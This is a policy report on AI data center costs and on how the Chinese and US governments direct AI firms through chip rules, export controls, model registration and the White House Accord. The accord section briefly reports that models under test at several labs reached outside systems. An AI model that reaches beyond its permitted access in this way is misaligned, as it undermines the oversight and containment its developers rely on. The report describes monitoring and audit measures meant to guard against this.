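At the start, the site earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.4 billion a year. A year's delay costs far less than that because the income is postponed, not lost, and the owner also buys the chips later. The loss comes mainly from receiving the profit a year late. A project worth $10 billion today is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or $9.43 billion, if all its income and spending come a year later. That loss of $566 million is close to the $543 million in the table. The figures for shorter delays are less reliable because the model discounts money in whole years, so a small change in the opening date can push a large chip purchase into the next year.

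The loss would be greater if the chips had already arrived. Epoch AI's totals imply roughly $3 billion of servers and networking for every 100 megawatts. If that equipment sat in a warehouse for a year, the owner would lose about $720 million at Epoch AI's factor of 0.24. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, which limits this risk today. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the risk to grow as companies commit to fixed delivery dates. A company that borrowed to build also pays interest while it waits, and lenders may renegotiate or withdraw.

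Delay ranks first in the table partly because the model assumes a high rental price, $10 an hour for a GB200 chip when the site opens. The cost of a delay depends on the value of the whole project, but the cost of electricity does not. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that a 5 percent change in revenue changes the project's value by about 8.5 percent. At that rate, if revenue were about 12 percent lower, the project would be worth $7.9 billion. A year's delay would then cost about $435 million, slightly less than a doubling of electricity prices would. The model therefore strongly supports the claim that time matters, but gives weaker support to the claim that "time swamps every other factor."

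In its country rankings, the UAE comes first of ten, with a site there worth 3.5 percent more than an American one. The estimated wait is two months shorter in the UAE, but in the model that adds only about 1 percent to a site's value, so most of the UAE's advantage must come from factors other than speed.

China is not among the ten countries, and adding its electricity prices and construction times would not be enough, because the model assumes that every country can buy the same chips at about the same price and rent them out for the same amount. For a generous estimate of China's advantages, suppose a Chinese site paid half as much for power as an American one and opened a full year sooner. Half-price power would add about $221 million, if a price cut helps as much as an equal rise hurts, and the extra year would add about $543 million. Together they are worth 7.6 percent of the site's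 value, and a 4.5 percent fall in revenue would cancel them. On ChinaTalk's figures, a site full of Huawei systems produces about half as much computing as an American site with the same power supply. Its revenue would therefore fall by far more than 4.5 percent unless its customers paid much higher prices, and its cheaper hardware and construction would recover only part of the loss.

### What the tax breaks are worth

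In the Carnegie model, state tax incentives are worth $338 million to the site, or 3.4 percent of its value. Losing them would reduce that value as much as a delay of about six months. Epoch AI's model implies an effect of similar size. It assumes that the owner pays no sales tax, because most states exempt data center equipment. If a state charged 6 percent on $30 billion of servers and networking for a 1 GW site, the tax would be $1.8 billion, or about $430 million a year over the life of the equipment. That would raise the yearly cost by 5 percent, more than the 3.5 percent a company would save if its electricity price were halved.

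The exemption can therefore influence which of two similar sites a company chooses. It is much less likely to determine whether the company builds at all, because a site without tax incentives is still worth about $9.7 billion in the Carnegie model. This fits the Georgia audit's estimate that most of the state's data centers would have come without the exemption.

The federal write-off matters even less, because it only delays tax. The write-off is worth $61 million over the life of the Carnegie site, which replaces its chips every four years.

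Very large tax breaks can still be worth as much as opening sooner. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that it could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as opening a year earlier. They oppose such offers, arguing that data centers are profitable enough without public money and that governments should shorten approvals instead. Their argument depends on their high estimate of profits. Where data centers earn less, they owe less tax on profits, and the price of power matters more.

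### What companies pay for speed

Developers' choices suggest that some of them value speed more than the Carnegie model allows. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, December 2025) estimated that a data center could earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. One month of that revenue, more than $800 million, exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of the annual electricity bill. This is why companies accept onsite power, which often costs much more than grid power. Microsoft signed contracts for over 5 GW of onsite power in the first part of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis (2026).

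Pandey and colleagues also wrote that opening a 400-megawatt site six months early is worth "billions." A site that size brings in $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion in revenue in half a year. But some of that revenue goes to costs, and a site that opens late can still earn the money later. Multiplying Carnegie's figure for a six-month delay by four, to match the 400-megawatt site, gives about $1.4 billion, even though Carnegie's model assumes higher rents.

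By August 2026, compute that a supplier could deliver quickly had a market price. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts the ordinary cost of renting a gigawatt of compute for a year at about $12 billion, based on $3 an hour for each chip. It reports that SpaceX charges $30 billion to $50 billion for the same amount and can deliver large amounts of compute within three to five months. At those prices, SpaceX could recover the cost of a data center in one to two years.

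Part of the premium pays for flexibility rather than speed. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google let the customer cancel with 90 days' notice, which is valuable when prices move quickly. SemiAnalysis also sells its forecasts to companies that build and finance data centers. Still, the size of the premium is consistent with what a frontier developer can earn. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic can make more than $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of chips serving customers. That estimate comes from a simulation, assumes the companies can find customers at their published prices, and excludes the cost of training the model. Even so, it helps explain why a developer might pay three or four times the ordinary rent. The Carnegie model counts only the rent, so it leaves out what the developer earns beyond that.

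### What the models leave out

None of these models limits the number of chips a company can buy. ChinaTalk assumes its Huawei site is full, but warns that Huawei cannot make enough systems and that many Chinese data centers stand idle for lack of advanced chips and customers. If the site received only half its systems, the building would cost the same, so each PFLOPS would cost about $74,000 instead of $55,000. That increase is more than six times what free electricity would save. Patel and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled enough foreign high-speed memory for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips, which would fill about eight sites of this size. ChinaTalk also leaves out chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or use abroad, which could increase their compute considerably.

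Private contracts are a second source of error. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt costs $12 billion a year at ordinary rents, about $14 billion under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and up to $50 billion from SpaceX. A modeler has to choose one price, and that choice can change the result more than any subsidy being tested. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that much of the relevant information is proprietary, and they trust the trends more than any single figure.

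Future rents are also hard to predict. The Carnegie model assumes that a chip's rent falls each year after its release, as rents did in the past, but in 2026 rents rose. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price of Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, and the newer B300 at $10.85. Both are near Carnegie's $10 and far above the $3 that Ontiveros and colleagues chose as a conservative figure. According to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an AI-generated brief, Nvidia said customers were renewing contracts for its older Hopper chips at twice the original price.

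If old chips stay this valuable, owners will keep them longer, and Epoch AI's seven-year case becomes more realistic than its three-year one. Electricity would then make up a larger share of the cost. If many new data centers open and push rents down, a developer that opens late with chips it has already bought will lose much more than the Carnegie model predicts, because it will miss the months when those chips earned the most.

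The models also leave out the value of being first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the advantage of early compute compounds, since a developer can use it to train a stronger model, win customers with that model and use it to help build the next one. They do not calculate this advantage, but for a single company it could be worth more than all the rent. For a country, the gain is smaller when one developer gets ahead by outbidding another for the same turbines or SpaceX contract, because total compute stays the same. A faster grid connection brings new compute into use sooner, if the chips are available.

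## How China directs its AI firms

Chinese and American officials both help decide which chips data centers in China can use. Chinese officials have told companies not to buy Nvidia products that the US government was willing to let them have. They also test chatbots before the public can use them, and in 2026 they made a startup undo its sale to an American company. The government publishes some of these rules in full, but others are known only from unnamed people quoted in the press.

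### How a plan becomes an order

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, sets the direction of policy to 2030 and mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. Most of the plan sets out aims rather than commands to companies. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China highlights its aims for compute. A national network would pool computing power and send work to data centers with idle chips. Local governments, which often built data centers to meet official targets without checking whether there was enough power or demand, would have to follow a central layout. Companies and agencies would move from their own servers to large public clouds.

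Pooling could add a lot of compute without new chips. If 50 cities each own 2,000 AI chips and keep 30 percent of them busy, raising that to 60 percent would put another 30,000 chips to work. But training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which chips scattered across 50 cities do badly. They are better suited to answering users' requests, which could free a developer's largest site for training. The restraint on local building may help frontier developers more than pooling does, because small sites compete with them for scarce chips.

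An aim becomes binding when lower-level officials write it into a rule, tender or target. In the plan, for example, the government promises to buy more Chinese technology. Charles Sun of Yale, also writing for DigiChina, reports that the finance ministry has proposed that agencies treat domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when comparing bids. A Chinese server priced at 120 would then count as 96 and beat a foreign one priced at 100, although the agency would still pay 120. Foreign servers would remain legal, but companies that want public contracts would have a strong reason to build on Chinese hardware.

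The AI Plus program works mainly through targets. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025 and wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Ministries and provinces are under pressure to meet these targets, so they look for applications to buy, subsidize or announce. Developers can ignore the targets, but most of the new public demand will be for applications.

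Such demands cost the government less than grants do. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, finds that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have leveled off or fallen since about 2022, as local budgets tightened. It concludes that Beijing is moving from spending toward mandates, which spread the cost across companies and institutions. It leaves open whether this is more efficient or merely creates unfunded obligations. The report's subsidy figures cover listed companies in many industries, so they are only indirect evidence about AI developers.

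The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents American companies that compete with Chinese ones, writes in its preface to Rhodium Group's *The Next Generation of Chinese Industrial Policy* (2026) that state intervention in China is broader than ever. This is compatible with RAND's view, because intervention can spread while spending falls. If both are right, Chinese budgets increasingly understate how much the state shapes the industry.

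### Limits on foreign chips

Restrictions on Nvidia chips are probably the most important way China directs its AI firms, and among the worst documented. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that new data centers with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on the rest.

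Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither order had a published text. Nvidia's collapse in China is consistent with the reports, but American export controls also contributed to it.

Without a text of the rule, it is unclear what counts as "state funding". The Export-Import Bank put 113 million yuan into Chindata's site in Huailai, a small part of the project's cost. If an investment of that kind counts, the rule could apply to the chips in a data center that is mostly privately funded. If only grants and majority state ownership count, companies such as Alibaba could keep their own sites outside the rule.

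### Registration of models

China publishes its rules for chatbots. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which the model must refuse at least 95 percent, and at least 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

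Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, was among the first to go through this process. Baidu unveiled it on March 16, 2023, but opened it to the general public only on August 31, after approval. Part of the wait was because the rules took effect only two weeks before the public release. Approval later became routine, and the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

Registration applies to services for the public in mainland China and exempts internal research. It can therefore delay a developer's revenue and user feedback, but it doesn't stop the developer from training the next model. Singer and Sheehan argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that Chinese policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how leaders judge the country's technological position and economy. The national standards agency (国家标准委) has also ordered work on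 a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, in *关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026).

### State shares and party committees

Beijing prefers state-owned companies in heavy industry and security-sensitive sectors but leaves AI largely to private firms. DiPippo and colleagues write that Beijing steers these firms through regulation, Communist Party organizations and "golden shares", small state stakes that carry unusual influence. In April 2021, for example, a company owned by state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, which a 1 percent stake would not normally bring.

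Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organizations to operate, and party rules require a branch wherever at least three party members work. ByteDance, for example, has a party committee. The law does not give these committees a vote on which models a private company trains, although their members may include senior managers.

The share purchase and the director's appointment are on record, but the board's discussions are private. The purchase came before ByteDance had a chatbot, when the company mattered politically in China mainly for its news and video, so the motive was more likely to control content than to direct AI research. The purchase shows that the state has access to decisions at a major developer, but outsiders cannot tell whether that access has ever changed a model.

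According to RAND's report, firms gain access to resources by showing that they follow party guidance, which can reward political positioning over commercial performance. A company may therefore change its plans even if no director or committee has asked it to.

### The sale of Manus and limits on travel

Manus, a startup that builds AI agents, is the clearest case of the state overruling a private decision. Its founders developed the product in China, then moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta bought the company that December for around $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). On January 8, China's commerce ministry said it would examine the deal.

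On April 27, 2026, the NDRC, China's planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Its statement was one line long (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) said only that the agency acted "in accordance with laws and regulations". Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, identifies the legal basis in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) as the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures of 2021, and calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign AI acquisition under them.

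Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots* points out that the deal formally took place outside China, since the buyer was American and the seller operated publicly through a Singapore company. Beijing reviewed it anyway, signaling that a company with Chinese roots cannot escape its control just by moving its registration.

The founders' treatment is less certain. According to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), unnamed people told the *Financial Times* in March that the NDRC had summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing, questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and barred them from leaving the country. KSL's *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus* later cited five sources for the same restriction. The NDRC's announcement does not mention the restriction. Chinese law lets the government stop citizens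 from leaving if their departure could endanger national security, but no official has said publicly that the government used this power in this case.

Manus said on August 11 that it would become independent again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). Its founders are back in charge, but it was still unclear in September who its future shareholders would be, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

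Reports of wider travel limits also rely on unnamed sources. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear they might reveal confidential information. Those who did go had to report their plans beforehand. The newspaper described this as guidance, not a general ban.

These controls could speed up or slow down AI development. They may keep skilled people and their code in China. But Meta offered about four times Manus's earlier valuation of $500 million, and investors who expect the state to block such a sale will pay less for the next startup. Chinese founders already struggle to raise private money. In this case, the direct effect on frontier training was small because Manus built its agents on other companies' models.

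### The October 2026 export draft

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalog of controlled exports, covering models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft also covers 17 technologies in solar power and biomedicine. Chinese law divides technology into three groups, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. Companies may not export prohibited technology, need the commerce ministry's approval to export restricted technology, and only have to register contracts for the rest.

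*跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (荣, 2026) sets out the draft's thresholds. A model's core technology is restricted if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. A model trained on "important" Chinese data is also restricted, and one trained on "core" data, the most sensitive class, is prohibited. An agent's planning technology is restricted if it can divide a task into at least 20 steps and complete them reliably.

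The compute threshold applies only to very large training runs. According to SemiAnalysis, a Huawei CloudMatrix system performs about 300 quadrillion operations per second. A hundred of these systems, with 38,400 chips in total, would need more than three months to reach 10^26 operations at an average of 40 percent of that speed. The ranking test may affect more developers. It is also harder to predict, because a model can fall out of the top ten when a competitor releases a better one.

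How a model reaches foreigners matters as much as its size. Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation gives the following treatment for restricted models:

| How the model leaves China | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not covered |
| The developer has already published the weights | Not covered |
| The developer newly releases it as open source | Automatic license |
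| The developer installs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic license possible |
| The developer installs it on other systems abroad | Full license required |

Three Chinese models exceed the 2-trillion-parameter threshold. Two, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, have open versions that fall outside the controls. The third, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, is closed, so Baidu would need a license to install it on a foreign customer's servers but could still sell access over the internet. The draft thus favors open release and remote access. Even an automatic license requires an application, so officials would learn of a restricted model's release in advance and could tighten the terms later.

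The draft also restricts design technology for some advanced AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16. Public consultation ended on November 15.

The ministry says the changes are routine, and its spokesperson said in published answers that officials had consulted leading companies beforehand. 荣 links the draft to Manus, which had moved to Singapore. Chinese critics had compared that move to taking a bath before going abroad. The Manus case probably made the draft more urgent, but it cannot explain the controls on solar panels and gene therapy.

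Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The options ranged from light registration to keeping the strongest future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The sources were right that controls were coming, but the published draft is much milder than the strictest option.

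### Whether Beijing wants general AI

Analysts disagree about the purpose of this direction. Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full Stack*, another RAND report, that Chinese policymakers want a strong, resilient AI industry and wide use of the technology, not a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also expect state support for research, talent and compute to speed up Chinese progress. Johnson (2025) replies in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, that the state pursues both AGI and wide use and treats each as helping the other.

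RAND's report starts from the State Council's 2017 goal for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan seeks leadership in theory, technology and applications, which does not depend on reaching AGI first. But Johnson finds that the same plan includes general AI as a research topic in mathematical theory. Its inclusion is good evidence that China was interested in general AI early on, but only weak evidence that it was a top priority.

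The other national documents Johnson cites are less explicit than his title suggests. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore AI's frontiers, but Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI. Johnson calls Xi's April 2025 remarks a "tacit endorsement". The passages he quotes from the AI Plus program concern agents, scientific models and their use in industry and government, which he describes as "AGI-adjacent". Most of these passages would also fit a policy concerned only with applications.

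His evidence from local governments is stronger. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and in its 2023 measures it promised to explore "new paths toward AGI". Shanghai followed with a program in 2025. Yet Inner Mongolia and Anhui used the same Chinese term for contests in innovative applications, so some officials seem to use it for large models generally.

Later national documents contain evidence for both sides. The 2026 five-year plan encourages "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI", but the government's work report for that year does not mention the subject. The translation is also disputed. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo translates the phrase as artificial general intelligence, while Johanna Costigan argues that it refers to a tool with many uses and lacks the American emphasis on humanlike intelligence. In her reading, the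 plan treats AGI as worth exploring but does not stake the country's future on it.

Costigan's reading fits the documents best, because AI Plus sets dates and percentages for adoption and nothing comparable exists for AGI. Johnson is right that Beijing has not rejected AGI, and the 2026 wording is more explicit than most of the national texts he had in 2025. The five-year plan proposes both to explore very large computing clusters, which would suit frontier training, and to make compute cheaper for small firms. If these aims conflict, how officials allocate scarce chips would be better evidence of their priorities than further slogans.

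Private developers can pursue AGI in the meantime. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to build it. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University notes that the plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches in state-funded projects. In some respects, then, Beijing is directing firms less closely.

### What direction does to the pace

The best argument for China's restrictions on Nvidia chips is that they help Chinese chipmakers learn by doing, by guaranteeing them customers even if Washington loosens its controls and Nvidia tries to return. But Huawei already cannot make enough systems to meet demand, so extra orders today would mostly lengthen its waiting list. Schaefer thinks that progress in chipmaking now depends on engineering, which the state can do little more to speed up, and that China would gain more quickly by making better use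 of its existing hardware.

DeepSeek's experience is the main evidence that state direction can set a firm back. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of its R1 model that January. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on them, even with Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, and a release planned for May was delayed. The report, which relies on unnamed sources, also mentions slow data labeling, so the chips may not explain the whole delay.

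If the report is accurate, the attempt delayed DeepSeek, a leading developer, by months, even though it was only encouraged, not ordered, to try. A developer with weaker engineers or no Nvidia chips to fall back on might have lost more time. DeepSeek has since recovered and released V4-Pro, an open-weight model that 荣 places in the global top ten. The work may also have taught Huawei how to fix its software, which would benefit other companies' models.

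Rules can also speed up deployment. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, credits early pilot programs and liability rules with helping robotaxis reach more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, compared with six in the United States. This evidence is limited to deployment, which required legal permission. Training a language model requires no comparable permission in either country.

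Sun gives several examples of companies that adopted Chinese chips before any formal requirement to do so. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before Beijing had finished the five-year plan, and Alibaba Cloud has built clusters of its own chips that serve more than 400 customers. Sun attributes these decisions to subsidies and public contracts. But Zhipu also had a reason to leave American chips regardless of what Beijing wanted, because Washington put it on its trade blacklist in January 2025. Alibaba can also earn money by selling its own chips and cloud services together.

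Other companies work around the rules, as Manus tried to do by moving to Singapore. Developers can also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, which a rule on hardware in Chinese data centers does not cover. An order may have no visible effect on the day it arrives if a firm has already complied or found a way around it, so comparing firms' models before and after that date would miss much of the effect. It would be more useful to compare developers that depend on state contracts or funding with equally capable ones that do not, starting well before the 2025 restrictions.

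## How the United States directs its AI firms

The US government's main power over the AI industry is its control of sales. It sets no targets for AI adoption and has no party committees inside companies, but companies need its permission to send advanced chips to China and, since November 2026, to put them in foreign data centers that do large amounts of computing for Chinese companies. In 2025 and 2026 the government also began to collect a share of some chip sales, became a large shareholder in Intel, and cut off a leading AI developer that refused the military's terms.

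### Export licenses and the government's share

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next two years. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of some closed models as part of a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the framework. BIS formally withdrew most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

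When BIS opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, it attached conditions that put American customers first. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. Nvidia may send China at most half as many H200s as it ships for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States before the chips leave.

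The rule lets the government collect a tariff on H200s sold to China because case-by-case review covers only chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse direct shipments from there to China, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States first and pay a 25 percent tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the tariff covers a narrow set of chips that are not for American use. Importers cannot reclaim it when the chips leave the country, according to EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026). The tariff on a board of eight H200s with a declared value of $215,000 would be $53,750.

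RegFollower notes that Trump's earlier suggestion of taking a share of the revenue worried constitutional lawyers. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a tariff on imports avoids that ban, at least in form. Under a previous, even looser arrangement, Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from weaker chips sold to China. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payments.

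The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, gave no reason. Chinese import restrictions may be a large part of it. Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Chinese officials had not approved large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion buys only about 90,000 chips at ChinaTalk's price for an eight-chip board. Most of the stock would have had to come from earlier quarters or other sellers.

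The tariff raised at most about $600 million from that quarter's sales, and less if the chips' declared value was below their selling price. Virginia, Ohio, Texas and Georgia give up about three times as much every quarter through tax exemptions for data centers.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies could get around the export controls by renting chips in other countries. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta that an Indonesian telecom company had bought. The chips did not enter China, and companies generally treated such deals as legal.

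A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close this route. It requires a license to supply advanced chips if the seller knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS defines "significant" by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 each. Frontier training takes far more chips than that, so the rule also covers much smaller customers.

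A company cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work across linked data centers, because BIS counts them together. The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Separately, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licenses for advanced chips, though companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption.

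The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the rule into force before seeking public comments, which it is accepting until January 19. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deals contestable. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

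### Shares, contracts and emergency powers

In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly chip-factory grants that Congress had funded but the Commerce Department had not yet paid. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its factories, which discourages the company from selling them. Intel agreed to the deal two weeks after Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive resign.

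Later stakes went mostly to mining companies. One exception is xLight, a startup developing lasers for chipmaking. In December 2025, the Commerce Department offered it up to $150 million in exchange for shares. None of these companies builds frontier models.

Washington put much more pressure on Anthropic in a 2026 dispute. The company's terms barred the Defense Department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. He threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, or to label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage. The threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that the models are both essential to defense and a danger to it.

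Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic sued, and on March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the ban and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case.

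The government had previously used the Defense Production Act on AI developers only to collect information. A 2023 order by President Biden used it to make companies report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as China's export draft. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Federal testing of new AI models now depends on their developers' consent. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The newspaper wrote that this effectively gives the government influence over new systems, but the center cannot legally block a release.

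The government also has scientific resources that companies want. Trump's Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025, directs the Energy Department to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and research data with AI. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and 20 other companies met officials that December. All 24 signed on as partners of the department and its laboratories, according to Briefly's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission*. If the laboratories share data that companies cannot find elsewhere, that data could help developers as police video helped Chinese facial-recognition firms, and draw them toward scientific uses.

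### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which "super intelligence" means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Under its four layers of checks, companies should monitor their frontier models during training and use, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and appoint a committee of independent directors to oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each already disclosed cases in which models under test reached outside systems.

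The accord contained no dates. On December 3 the administration's AI task force met the companies, and the White House published some:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

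The auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the wording on the board meeting, which commits companies only to try.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies write their own standards and hire their own auditors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". A company would face no penalty for missing a deadline, though it might be sued for deceiving customers or investors if it lied about its compliance.

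Although signing was described as voluntary, the signers may not have felt entirely free to refuse. Nvidia needs export licenses, SpaceX, which owns xAI, depends on federal contracts, and Anthropic had already faced consequences for refusing. RAND describes Chinese firms that follow official guidance to keep their access to resources, and that description could partly fit the signers. This is only an inference from their circumstances, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell heavily to the government, did not sign.

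### Proposals to delay or block training

According to the accord, its measures might one day become law. No federal law currently lets an agency stop a company from training a model, but several proposals from late 2026 would change that.

The most sweeping bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Sanders calls AI a national emergency. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI systems already in use.

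Anthropic circulated a much narrower draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

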